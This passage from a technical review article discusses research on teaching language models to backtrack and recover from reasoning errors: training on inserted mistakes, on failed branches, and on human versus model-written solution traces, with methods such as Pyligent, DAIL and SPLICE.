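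To teach a model to do this, the Diligent Learner starts from the end of each golden path. Developers give the model everything except the last step and have it propose several endings. Correct endings become examples of how to finish, and incorrect ones become examples of when to go back. Developers then remove another step and repeat until the model starts from the problem alone. As in DAgger, the model learns from its own mistakes, but a checker replaces the expert.

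Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the search stays manageable if the assumptions hold. Suppose solutions have fewer than 50 steps and the model proposes a correct next step 20% of the time. With 35 tries allowed per step, the model would have at least an 80% chance of success and would backtrack at most 1,666 times. Without backtracking, its chance of getting a long solution right would be close to zero.

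In this example, the basic version of the theorem also requires the model to go back to exactly the right place in all but one of every 10,000 cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that the requirement can be much looser if the model errs by not going back far enough. Suppose that in the earlier algebra problem, the model wrote 6 instead of 36 and noticed a problem only when it checked the pair (7, 12). If it returns to the list of divisors, the equation is still wrong, but it can go back further after the next failed check. If it restarts the problem, it has to repeat the correct work, perhaps making new mistakes. A model that often goes back too far may never finish.

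Always going back one step can also fail, because the model may try every variation of a plan that was wrong from the start. In one example, this takes exponentially many attempts.

The theory explains what can go wrong more convincingly than it predicts what happens in ordinary mathematics. In the maze, the key choice depends on a rule that is especially hard to learn, while real problems often contain clues. The first assumption may also fail in long solutions. *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measured γ on a logic task and found that it fell sharply with depth in small models but less in the strongest ones.

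Backtracking isn't always worth the effort either. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), models that learned to backtrack did well on Sudoku, where a search can go many steps deep. On a number game with only three levels of choices, producing several direct solutions worked better. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua did not test their method on real solutions. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues later tried a version of it on puzzles.

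### What the model brings with it

These theories mostly treat the clean solutions as the learner's only source of information, but developers start with a model already trained on a vast amount of text. That text includes forum replies that point out a sign error and lecture notes that explain why a natural first attempt fails. The model may therefore be able to correct many mistakes before fine-tuning.

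Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that some texts record failed attempts, but argue that they cover only a small part of what could go wrong. They also note that a model's mistakes may differ from the ones it has read about. This difference probably matters less for sign errors, which look much the same whoever makes them, than for a bad choice of strategy in a long proof.

Fine-tuning could also make the model less likely to use what it has already learned. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so when the expert goes straight on to the next line, training makes that line more likely and the alternatives, including stopping to check, less likely on average. The expert's line was correct, so a check may have been unnecessary there, but the model could also skip the check when a similar-looking line is wrong. We can't tell from the theory how often this happens.

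A large model may also be able to fill in missing steps. If it can clear the fractions in 1/x + 1/y = 1/6 without writing anything down, a solution that omits the algebra may do no harm. LeAct gives this idea some support, since even a small model could write useful explanations after some initial training. But like a student, a large model may miss a gap that isn't obvious, such as the missing argument about negative factors.

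Larger models also tend to make fewer mistakes in the first place, which helps most with short solutions. A model that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps would complete 50 steps without one about 95% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time.

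## Experiments on puzzles and synthetic problems: training on mistakes and their corrections

In theory, a model trained only on solutions without mistakes may be unable to recover from a mistake of its own. An obvious remedy is to add mistakes and their corrections to the training data. Researchers have mostly tested this on puzzles and computer-generated problems, because a program can check every step and produce two matching sets of training data, one with mistakes and one without.

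Matching sets are much harder to make from real expert solutions. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that people who notice an error while writing usually delete it.

### Building an example with a mistake

The simplest method is to take a correct solution, insert a wrong step, add a marker that means "go back", and then continue correctly. For 1/x + 1/y = 1/6, the training text might read:

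> Clearing the fractions gives xy − 6x − 6y = 0. Adding 36 to both sides gives (x − 6)(y − 6) = 6. That step is wrong, so go back. Adding 36 to both sides gives (x − 6)(y − 6) = 36.

Ordinary fine-tuning would make every token of this text more probable, including the wrong equation. To prevent that, developers can leave the wrong tokens out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. This is called loss masking. Training then maximises

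Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 for tokens in the wrong step and 1 for all others. The model still reads the wrong equation and learns what to write after it, but training doesn't directly teach it to write that equation. A method called SPLICE takes the opposite approach and deletes errors from traces.

The source of the wrong steps matters a great deal. They can come from a program that alters correct steps, the dead ends of a search algorithm, a stronger model, or failed attempts by the model being trained.

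### Two experiments from 2024

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, players can make 50 from 2, 3, 5 and 10 with 10 × 5 × (3 − 2). The researchers ran simple search algorithms on 500,000 problems and recorded everything the algorithms tried. Only about 57% of these searches reached the target.

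They trained one small model from scratch on the searches and another on just the correct path for each of the 500,000 problems. The model trained on searches had seen fewer correct solutions, but it solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for the other. Some of the gain may come from having more tries, since a written-out search can include many attempts, while the other model wrote only one path.

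Ye and colleagues used school-style word problems in which some quantities depend on others. Suppose a tin holds 5 pens, a bag holds 3 more than a tin, and a box holds twice as many as a bag. A solver who starts with the box has skipped a step, because the number in the bag is still unknown. The researchers inserted mistakes of this kind into the solutions. In their format, the solution to this problem would start with the box, go back to the bag (5 + 3 = 8), and then return to the box (2 × 8 = 16).

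Models were pretrained on either clean solutions or solutions containing errors, with the same total number of tokens. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On test problems that needed 23, accuracy rose from 78% with clean data to about 94% when each step in the training solutions had a 50% chance of starting with a mistake.

Masking the mistakes made little difference. The models also did not become careless, going back less than 0.3 times per problem on average when the chance of a mistake was 20%. A correct step can remain the most likely choice even in data full of errors. For example, if half the steps are wrong and each step has two correct options and eight wrong ones, each correct option appears about 25% of the time and each wrong one about 6%.

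Adding the corrections after pretraining worked much less well. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on clean solutions and fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. On the 23-operation problems, the smallest version of LoRA lowered accuracy from 78% to 63%, or to 74% with masking. A much larger version reached only 79%. Updating all the weights raised accuracy to 88%, but took as much training data as pretraining.

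The model mainly had difficulty correcting mistakes. Even when it had been trained only on solutions without mistakes, the researchers could tell from its internal activity, with 99% accuracy, whether a quantity was ready to be calculated. That figure fell to about 60% at the points where the model had gone wrong. When the researchers used this signal to make the model retry a step, the model's accuracy rose by only about two points.

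They also found an easy way to add mistakes to correct solutions. They took a quantity from later in the solution, mentioned it too early, and then backtracked. Used sparingly, this worked almost as well as carefully designed mistakes, but accuracy fell sharply when the chance of a mistake was 50%. Training on these mistakes teaches the model not to skip steps, which is useful if expert solutions tend to skip them. However, this was the only kind of mistake in the study, and they always corrected it before it could affect anything else.

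### Inserted mistakes and real ones

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, got a much more discouraging result. They fine-tuned three small models on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In one version, 20% of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and then the correct step. The researchers masked the wrong steps.

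Training on mistakes and their corrections brought little or no improvement in multiplication over training on clean solutions. In Sudoku, two of the three models gained about 10 percentage points and the third gained nothing.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after an error and had the models continue. The studies of students lacked this kind of direct test. On Sudoku, a model from the Qwen family recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of errors made by a copy of itself that had trained on clean solutions. In multiplication, it recognised 78% of the copy's errors but corrected only 40%. Sometimes it identified a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again. The researchers did not count how often the models flagged correct steps as errors.

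In multiplication, the program that inserted errors could reproduce more than 95% of the model's real mistakes exactly if it had 10,000 tries at the same step. Wu and colleagues conclude that the context of an error matters as well as the wrong number itself. A model that can do a sum correctly will easily notice an error inserted into it, but when the model made the error itself, whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again.

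Ye and colleagues' success with inserted mistakes doesn't necessarily contradict this. They trained models from scratch on a single kind of mistake, and they too got poor results from lightweight fine-tuning.

### Learning from failed branches

Beresnev and colleagues trained models on the models' own failures. Their system, Pyligent, implements the Diligent Learner theory. The model can add a step, finish with an answer, or backtrack to an earlier numbered step and give a reason.

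Pyligent first trains the model on correct solutions. The model then tries to complete partial solutions, as in the theory, while a checker tests its work. Suppose the model leaves the correct path after step 1 and the checker rejects step 4. In the resulting training example, the model reads everything up to step 4 and learns to backtrack to step 1 and repeat the checker's reason for the rejection. The wrong steps are only context, so the effect is the same as masking them. Successful branches become examples of how to continue or finish.

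When the finished model backtracks, the program removes the failed branch from the model's context. The model could then make the same mistake again, so the program leaves a short note giving the reason for the failure and the first and last steps of the branch. These notes clearly improved the Sudoku scores.

The table compares Pyligent with ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions. The Sudoku grids were 4 × 4, and the "expert" puzzles had the fewest numbers filled in. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time.

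| Task | Correct solutions only | Pyligent | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden graphs | 3.8% | 76.5% | 72.7 |
| Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% | 17 |
| Sudoku, expert | 48% | 66% | 18 |
| Sudoku with written reasons, mixed | 31% | 58% | 27 |
| Sudoku with written reasons, expert | 20% | 34% | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 29.4% | 50.4% | 21 |

The paper's abstract gives the Blocksworld gain as 13 points, but its detailed results show 21.

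Not all of these gains came from learning to backtrack. Pyligent also gave the model extra successful examples from its own attempts. Of the Blocksworld tasks that only the Pyligent model solved, just over 11% involved a backtrack, so in most cases it had simply become better at planning.

Training on the model's own current mistakes may also have helped. Beresnev and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on Pyligent's final dataset, and it solved 69% to 74% of the mixed Sudoku puzzles. That was more than the model trained on correct solutions alone, but fewer than the model that went through the whole process. The result fits Wu and colleagues' explanation, although the repeated rounds may have helped in other ways.

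Tripling the training on failed branches made the model better at choosing where to return, but it usually solved fewer puzzles. The model still has to find a better step after it backtracks.

The Sudoku and Blocksworld experiments used a form of LoRA, which had worked poorly for Ye and colleagues. Ye's models had been trained only on clean, artificial problems, whereas Beresnev and colleagues started with Qwen3, which had already been trained on a vast range of text. Qwen3 may have needed to learn only when to use an ability it already had.

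### Why the hidden graphs gained most

In the hidden-graph task, the model has to travel from a start point to a goal through a network of links. It sees only the links out of its current position, and a link that looks fine may lead to a dead end several moves later. Path-finding is a common test of reasoning, and *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it to study backtracking theoretically.

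The correct routes used for training depend on information that the model doesn't have when it chooses a link. The model can learn from these routes how to write a move, but it can't tell which link is right in a new network. As in the earlier maze with two entrances, it has to guess, so being able to go back and try another link helps a great deal.

In Sudoku, the model is given the whole grid, so correct solutions can teach it to avoid mistakes by choosing better. It also had less room to improve, since it already solved 65% of the mixed puzzles. Many mathematics problems, such as the earlier factoring of 3403, lie somewhere in between.

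The hidden graphs also make errors unusually easy to detect, because the model has no links left to follow when it reaches a dead end. It mainly has to learn where to return, and 48% of its backtracks went to exactly the right place.

### Learning to look as if it is correcting itself

In *Project Aletheia*, Dixit, Liang and Telang (2026) used logic puzzles in which each variable is true or false and the solver must satisfy every constraint. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 496 solutions that included conflicts and corrections. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a smaller model on these solutions and another copy on the same solutions with the conflicts removed. They did not mask the wrong steps.

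On 40 new puzzles, the copy that had seen conflicts backtracked on two (5%), and the other never did. Dixit and colleagues take this as evidence that a small model can learn to correct itself. But even if the training made no difference, both backtracks would come from the first copy about a quarter of the time. The researchers also don't report how many puzzles either copy solved.

Their example of a correction isn't convincing either. The model sets a variable to false because the first constraint requires it, finds that this breaks the second constraint, and changes the variable to true. That should break the first constraint, so the model seems to have replaced one error with another.

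*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning in ordinary language, including questions about logic, science and tax law. A language model translated each step into formal logic, and a program called a solver checked whether the step followed. When a step failed, the model answering the question tried again. The researchers then built about 6,000 training examples, many of which contained one of the model's rejected steps, a marker to go back and a verified continuation.

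After fine-tuning, Llama-8B answered 68% of the questions correctly, up from 55%. Hu and colleagues' combined score, which credits each correct answer for the share of its steps that passed the check, rose from 32% to 39%. The original model scored 47% when the solver checked its steps as it worked, so fine-tuning could not fully replace the solver.

The combined score rose to 39% because more of Llama's answers were right, even though the share of its steps that failed the check also rose, from about 42% to about 45%. That share may make the final reasoning look worse than it was if it includes steps that the model later withdrew. In a separate comparison using a Qwen model, examples with backtracking led to more verified steps than examples without it on all eight tests. So there is some evidence that the corrections helped, but the model still wrote many steps that the solver could not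 verify.

### How much backtracking is useful?

Backtracking uses computation that a model could use for fresh attempts. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* compared one long search with several direct attempts at the number game Countdown, giving both approaches the same amount of computation. The direct attempts did better, partly because of the training data. The model trained on searches copied the search algorithm's inefficient exploration, and that algorithm solved only 57% of the training problems. Making the model 48 times larger did not help. The model trained only on correct solutions found better strategies of its own.

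The written searches were also too detailed. When the researchers left out one intermediate step that the model could work out internally, it did about as well as the one that made direct attempts. Leaving out steps can therefore improve training data if the model can fill them in, much as advanced students sometimes learn more from less detailed examples.

The comparison favours direct attempts in one respect, because it counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. This is reasonable in Countdown, where answers are easy to check. It would be less useful for a long proof, where someone would have to read every attempt to find the correct one.

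Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of backtracks in the examples that models were trained on before reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, full-sized Sudoku and Arc 1D, where the task is to find the rule that changes one row of numbers into another. The table shows the final accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

| Puzzle | No backtracks | One | Two (five in Sudoku) | Three (ten in Sudoku) |
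|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Countdown | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Sudoku | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles call for more backtracking. The general pattern held for the three main models they tested, but training was evidently unstable, so the exact numbers are not reliable. A smaller Qwen model solved 14% of the Sudoku puzzles when trained with no backtracks, 0% with one, 29% with five and 0% with ten.

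In another experiment, the model trained on its own attempts, without added backtracks. Attempts that ended in wrong answers still prepared it for reinforcement learning on most tasks, but pairing solutions with the wrong problems ruined the training. A model can apparently benefit from practising the form of a solution even when the content is wrong, as long as the solution is about the right problem.

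### What exact checkers make easy

In most of these experiments, a program could detect exactly when a solution had broken a rule or reached a dead end, and could generate as many new problems as the researchers needed. To do the same with expert solutions, researchers would first have to decide what counts as a mistake. If a solution skips a step, a checker has to work out whether the step is obvious, difficult or false. Hu and colleagues' system relies on a language model to translate each step into logic, so a bad translation can make a sound step fail or a faulty one pass. Formal proof languages allow exact checks in mathematics, but someone first has to translate the solution and fill in the missing steps.

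Inserted mistakes are also less informative than many real false starts, because randomly altering a number doesn't produce a partly useful attempt or a reason to abandon it. In the earlier record for 1/x + 1/y = 1/6, the solver abandoned a nearly complete list of values for x. A good training example would show what was useful about that attempt and why the solver gave it up.

Reasoning can also be correct but useless. A program that checked only whether each step followed from the last could have marked the long area calculation by Schoenfeld's two students as valid without ever signaling that they should stop.

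## Experiments with real expert solutions as training data

Du and colleagues asked experts to write out their thinking on real mathematics problems, so that the training text would include false starts and checks. They found that 50 of the resulting solutions were much worse training data than 50 traces from a language model.

### Asking experts to write out their thinking

The experts were volunteers, all former competition contestants who had become college students, professors or engineers. They solved 50 problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums, mostly between the level of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and that of the national olympiad. One asks for all integer solutions of x² + 2y² = z². The solutions went through four versions:

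1. The volunteers recorded their thinking in great detail, with instructions not to copy the style of reasoning models.
2. They divided each solution into phases, with headings such as "Let's consider a straightforward approach", "But wait..." and "Let's try another approach".
3. They added a section near the start that tried special cases or a much simpler version of the problem.
4. They rearranged the steps into the order in which someone might discover them.

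These solutions averaged about 2,700 to 3,200 tokens, far longer than textbook solutions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on each version and tested it on 256 recent competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. For comparison, they trained it on traces for the same 50 problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model in the same family. They also tried solutions from an ordinary chat model prompted to think aloud.

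| Training data | Solutions | Pass@1 | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 | 50 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3 | 50 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4, edited by the chat model | 50 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Chat model's solutions | 2,499 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| Reasoning model's traces | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

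None of the revisions improved on the first version. The closest thing to an untrained baseline is the same Qwen model with 20 of the reasoning traces in its prompt, which scored 5.4%. Compared with that, the model learned very little from the human solutions, though they may not have harmed it. In the last column, where the most common of 64 answers counted, the model trained on the first version did about as well as the one trained on the chat model's solutions, so it was less consistent but not much less able to find the answer.

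Du and colleagues also tried to create false starts artificially. They gave the chat model a wrong attempt and a correct solution to the same problem, and had it merge them into one text containing a mistake and its correction. Training on nearly 5,000 of these texts produced a score of 11.1%, compared with 11.5% for the unedited solutions. Adding a mistake and its correction was not enough, as with the errors that Wu and colleagues inserted into multiplication problems.

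### What a model learns from a reasoning trace

The reasoning model's traces remained effective training data even when Du and colleagues damaged them. Training on 50 traces with wrong final answers gave a score of 21.2%, and training on correct traces with the ten most common phrases like "but wait" removed gave 18.7%. Neither result is clearly different from the original 19.3%, since other sets of 50 correct traces of similar length gave scores up to 21.2%. The "But wait..." headings in the second human version therefore imitated a feature that the training didn't require.

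Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, made more of these changes on a larger scale. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ, then repeated the training with altered versions of those traces. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% |
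| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Half the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All "wait"-type phrases removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |
| All thinking deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a trace's structure matters much more than the content of its steps. They define structure as how each step responds to earlier ones, for example by checking a result or abandoning an approach. When they shuffled the steps, the model learned the vocabulary of reasoning but not what it is for. More than 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

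The conclusion goes too far if it means that content hardly matters. A trace with a wrong answer can consist mostly of correct steps, and replacing every digit ruined the training. Two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so one answer changes those scores by about three percentage points, and the smaller differences in the table may be partly luck.

The last row is the closest to training on clean expert solutions. Each trace ended with a complete step-by-step solution, and the model trained on only those solutions did worse than it had before training. The solutions all came from one model, so differences between human authors can't explain the result.

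Li and colleagues got a similar result with NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of short worked solutions. After they trained the model on these solutions, its accuracy fell on all four tests. On a standard set of 500 competition problems, it dropped from 84.8% to 70.4%. The model's answers also became shorter.

One of the short answers they print shows what can go wrong. The problem asks for how many integers n the expression

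√[(log(n²) − (log n)²) / (log n − 3)]

is a real number, with logarithms to base 10. The answer assumes that the denominator must be positive, so n must be greater than 1,000. It then finds that the numerator requires n to be between 1 and 100. It notes that these conditions contradict each other, drops the first and concludes that there are 100 such integers. But the fraction can also be positive when both parts are negative, which happens for n from 101 to 999. With n = 1 and n = 100, where the fraction is zero, the correct total is 901. The contradiction was a clear sign of an error, and the text even mentions it, but what follows is an excuse for continuing instead of a search for the mistake.

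### Why the human solutions did so badly

Du and colleagues' main explanation is that several people wrote the human solutions, each in their own way, while a single model wrote all the traces. Having the chat model edit the human solutions made their style more uniform and doubled pass@1, although it also cut their average length by more than half. But the chat model's own solutions were uniform too, and training on 2,499 of them gave a pass@1 of only 12.3%. Uniformity might therefore explain why the human solutions did worse than the chat model's, but not why the reasoning traces did so much better than both.

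Fifty solutions is also a very small dataset, but 50 reasoning traces were enough, and even 20 gave 17.1%. Twenty examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so they more likely prompted it to use abilities it already had. The same traces did not work on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. A larger collection of human solutions might still help if it let the model learn what solutions by different authors have in common.

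Another possibility is that the human text was too far from the model's own way of writing. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested this by fine-tuning two Gemma models on competition problems, using either human solutions or solutions from a larger Gemma model. They also told the larger model to paraphrase the human solutions, keeping them correct and adding no new details.

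| Training solutions | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Gemma, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 17% | 30% |
| Human, paraphrased | 20% | 37% |
| Model, right answers | 23% | 34% |
| Model, wrong answers | 19% | 32% |

Even the solutions with wrong answers were slightly better training data than correct human ones. The larger Gemma model was not a reasoning model, so this advantage is unlikely to come from the long searches and repeated checks found in traces like QwQ's. The gain from paraphrasing is the best evidence that wording matters, because paraphrasing was supposed to keep the method and answer the same.

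Chandra and colleagues measured distance by how predictable the text was to the model before training. By this measure, paraphrasing made the human solutions only slightly more familiar, which seems a small change to explain a gain of seven points. The paraphrases may also have been clearer in ways the measure doesn't capture. The researchers report the highest test accuracy each model reached during training, which inflates every score and makes small differences less reliable.

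Familiarity isn't enough by itself, either. The larger model also wrote deliberately flawed solutions, full of invented formulas and false lemmas. These were more predictable to the smaller model than human solutions, but training on them lowered its accuracy to 8%. *Hint Tuning* (2026) offers some further evidence that style matters, since traces from the model being trained worked better than traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

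In Du and colleagues' fourth version, volunteers rearranged the steps to counter reconstruction after the fact. This version scored 4.5%, compared with 3.9% for the third, so the new order made little or no difference. Reconstruction could still be a cause, because the volunteers already knew the answers when they rearranged the steps, and reordering can't restore an idea they had considered for a few seconds and forgotten. Their "But wait..." passages may also have been reconstructed, since someone who knows the solution can easily invent a mistake that is convenient to correct. Think-aloud records would be a better test.

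### Expanding a solution in the model's own words

If style and missing steps are part of the problem, developers could have the model rewrite the expert's solution before training on it. Mendes and colleagues did this in a method called Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL). They first tested ordinary fine-tuning by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct directly on the 417 AIME solutions. The model then did very well on those problems but worse on new ones than it had before the training.

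They distinguish two kinds of shortcut that a model might learn to imitate. A *didactic shortcut* is a gap that an expert leaves for human readers to fill in. A *rationalization shortcut* is a weak or false step that a model writes to reach the result in a solution it has been given.

The solution to 1/x + 1/y = 1/6 can illustrate both kinds of shortcut. The unexplained jump to (x − 6)(y − 6) = 36 is a didactic shortcut. Suppose a model is given this solution, expands the algebra and mistakenly gets 6 on the right-hand side. If it writes 36 anyway because the given solution has 36, it has taken a rationalization shortcut. The result is correct, but another model trained on this reasoning would learn to produce a number without deriving it.

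DAIL deals with each kind in turn. In the first step, a frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, receives the problem and the expert's solution, with instructions to solve the problem as if for the first time, derive every result and not mention the expert's solution. For the AIME problems, the resulting text averaged about four times the length of the expert's.

Reasoning models such as Qwen3 kept referring to the solution despite these instructions and corrected themselves less often than usual. For these models, Mendes and colleagues had a copy of the model that wasn't shown the solution propose each token. They kept the token if the teacher gave it a probability of at least 0.8, and otherwise used a token from the teacher instead.

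The second step discourages rationalization. It uses another copy of the model, which receives only the final answer and a list of intermediate results. For the sample problem, that list might include 36, 7 and 42, with nothing to connect them. This copy tends to jump from one number to the next, so the researchers train the student to resemble the teacher while moving slightly away from the copy that jumps:

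loss = D(student, teacher) − 0.1 × D(student, jumping copy).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. The student's input is only the problem and the text so far. Training favours tokens the teacher is likely to generate, but less so if the jumping copy is likely to generate them too.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tests.

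| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@128 before | Pass@128 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |

The trained model solved more problems when given 128 attempts (pass@128), but it was no more likely to be right on a single attempt (pass@1). If the training had made it much better at catching its own mistakes, we would expect pass@1 to rise too. Mendes and colleagues mainly wanted to raise pass@128, which helps only if something can pick out the correct attempt.

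Most of the benefit on BeyondAIME seems to come from the expanded solutions. In one comparison, imitating the teacher alone raised pass@128 from 41% to 44%, and adding the penalty for jumping raised it to 46%. The test has only 100 problems, so the extra gain is two problems. The expert's reasoning also mattered, because when the researchers gave the model only the final answer and had it write a justification, training on the result lowered performance.

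Mendes and colleagues also trained Qwen3 on the 669 olympiad proofs. It then solved about as many problems as before, using half as many tokens. They cut off the training texts for reasoning models after 256 tokens to stop them from repeatedly going over the expert's method. That leaves little room to try something, discover that it failed and recover. DAIL can fill in an expert's missing steps, and perhaps the reasons for them, but it was not designed to restore the expert's false starts. It also needs a capable model to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, did not improve.

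### Using a solution to repair failed attempts

A model can also use an expert solution to check its own work. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model one of its failed attempts and a human reference solution. The model compared the two, found the first wrong step and wrote a replacement for it.

They tested these replacements on 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. When the model resumed from just before its mistake, 0.07% of its continuations succeeded. When it resumed after a replacement step it had written while consulting the human solution, 1.56% did. Replacements it wrote without the human solution raised the success rate only to 0.17%. As with Pyligent, the model also needed a better next step, and here it needed the expert's solution to find one.

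To prepare the model for reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the correct opening of each attempt followed by the replacement step. The training text omitted the wrong step, so the model learned what to write in its place but had no examples of noticing a mistake after writing it.

*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPLICE, a method for repairing whole reasoning traces. A 30-billion-parameter reasoning model writes the traces, a stronger model acts as tutor, and a 4-billion-parameter model later trains on the results. Only the tutor sees the human solution, which comes from the Art of Problem Solving forums.

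The tutor divides the human solution into small steps and checks the writer's work against them. If the work is wrong or has stalled, the program deletes everything after the last useful paragraph. The tutor then adds a hint in the writer's own style, and the writer continues from there. Suppose the writer keeps trying values of x in the sample problem without finding where the list ends. The mildest hint would give only the next goal, such as turning the equation into a product. If that didn't help, later hints would give the method, and the strongest would give the completed step.

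The writer often ignored hints or dismissed them with a "Wait" or an "Actually", so the researchers blocked a list of such words for 200 tokens after each hint. Second-guessing helps a reasoning model question its own mistakes, but it can also lead the model to reject good advice.

SPLICE produced 2,130 accepted traces from 2,500 problems. The writer solved 768 of the problems without help, and the other 1,362 traces contain at least one hint. The researchers removed 121 traces that the process had damaged, then compared the remaining 2,009 with the writer's unaided traces for all 2,500 problems and with the 768 successful ones alone.

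| Training traces | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score, out of 7 | Proof attempts scoring 6 or more, of 1,440 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided traces | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Unaided successes only | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| SPLICE | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |

The gain over all the unaided traces is statistically reliable on both tests, with 95% intervals of 1.0 to 6.9 percentage points for AIME and 0.09 to 0.27 for the proof score. The gain in the mean proof score over the unaided successes could be due to chance. All the scores are also very low. Even after SPLICE training, two-thirds of the proofs scored less than 1 out of 7.

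Some of the improvement could come from the tutor's own mathematical ability rather than from the human solutions. The tutor was stronger than both other models, and Mahdavi and colleagues did not test a weaker tutor with the same solutions.

### Should the failed passages stay?

SPLICE improves a model by deleting mistakes, while the puzzle experiments found gains from training on mistakes and their corrections. These results need not conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. The puzzle experiments compared clean solutions with solutions in which a mistake led to a correction. Mahdavi and colleagues compared repaired traces with a collection in which most attempts had failed without being corrected, and so were poor examples of how to recover from a mistake.

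They don't claim that keeping the failed passages would have been worse, and they cite Chandra and colleagues' finding that traces with wrong answers can be useful. Some of the writer's own corrections can also survive SPLICE, because the tutor counts a paragraph as useful if it identifies an error or repairs an earlier one. To test whether keeping the failed passages is worse, researchers could train one model on SPLICE traces and another on the same traces with each failed passage restored before the hint but masked from the loss.

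The proof attempts show one sign that deleting failures has a downside. The model trained on all the unaided traces got stuck repeating itself in about 6% of its attempts, compared with about 23% after training on unaided successes alone and about 34% after SPLICE training. Perhaps a model learns something about how to stop from failed attempts. But the datasets also differed in size and in their use of hints, and removing the traces with the most hints made repetition less common.

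SPLICE also taught the model to write hints for itself. In 30.5% of its proof attempts, the model wrote questions to itself at a difficult point, in the style of the tutor, then explored a wider range of next steps. On the same problem, attempts with these hints scored only 0.16 points higher than attempts without them. The hints tended to appear on problems that the model could partly solve anyway.

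Mahdavi and colleagues also discuss a risk for methods like DAIL, in which a teacher reads the solution before writing. Kaur and colleagues found that this kind of training can lower a reasoning model's accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms. A teacher that knows the answer rarely needs to stop and try another approach, so the student learns to do this less often. Mendes and colleagues noticed the same lack of self-correction in their teacher's text. Their results show that the damage can be avoided, at least when the student writes part of the text without seeing the solution.

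### When the training data contain no reasoning

A company that fine-tunes a reasoning model on its own worked solutions may have only the finished answers. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) studied how training on such answers affects the model. They fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. Each training answer had an explanation and then the result, much like a short worked solution, but no separate reasoning trace.

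They then counted how often each model still wrote a complete reasoning trace before answering. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the rate on chemistry questions fell to zero while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have thought the training had worked.

The habit also spread to other subjects. On school-style arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace only 60% of the time, and its overall accuracy was 80%. It was right 98% of the time when it wrote a complete trace, which implies only about 53% when it didn't. The problems where it skipped the trace might have been harder, but the model had clearly kept much of its ability to reason.

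The results depended on whether developers represented a missing trace with an empty reasoning block or left the block out. For a Llama model, omitting the block reduced complete traces on chemistry questions to zero, while an empty block preserved them 71% of the time. Qwen3-8B kept its traces better on other tasks when the block was omitted. In both cases, the model's default format did more harm.

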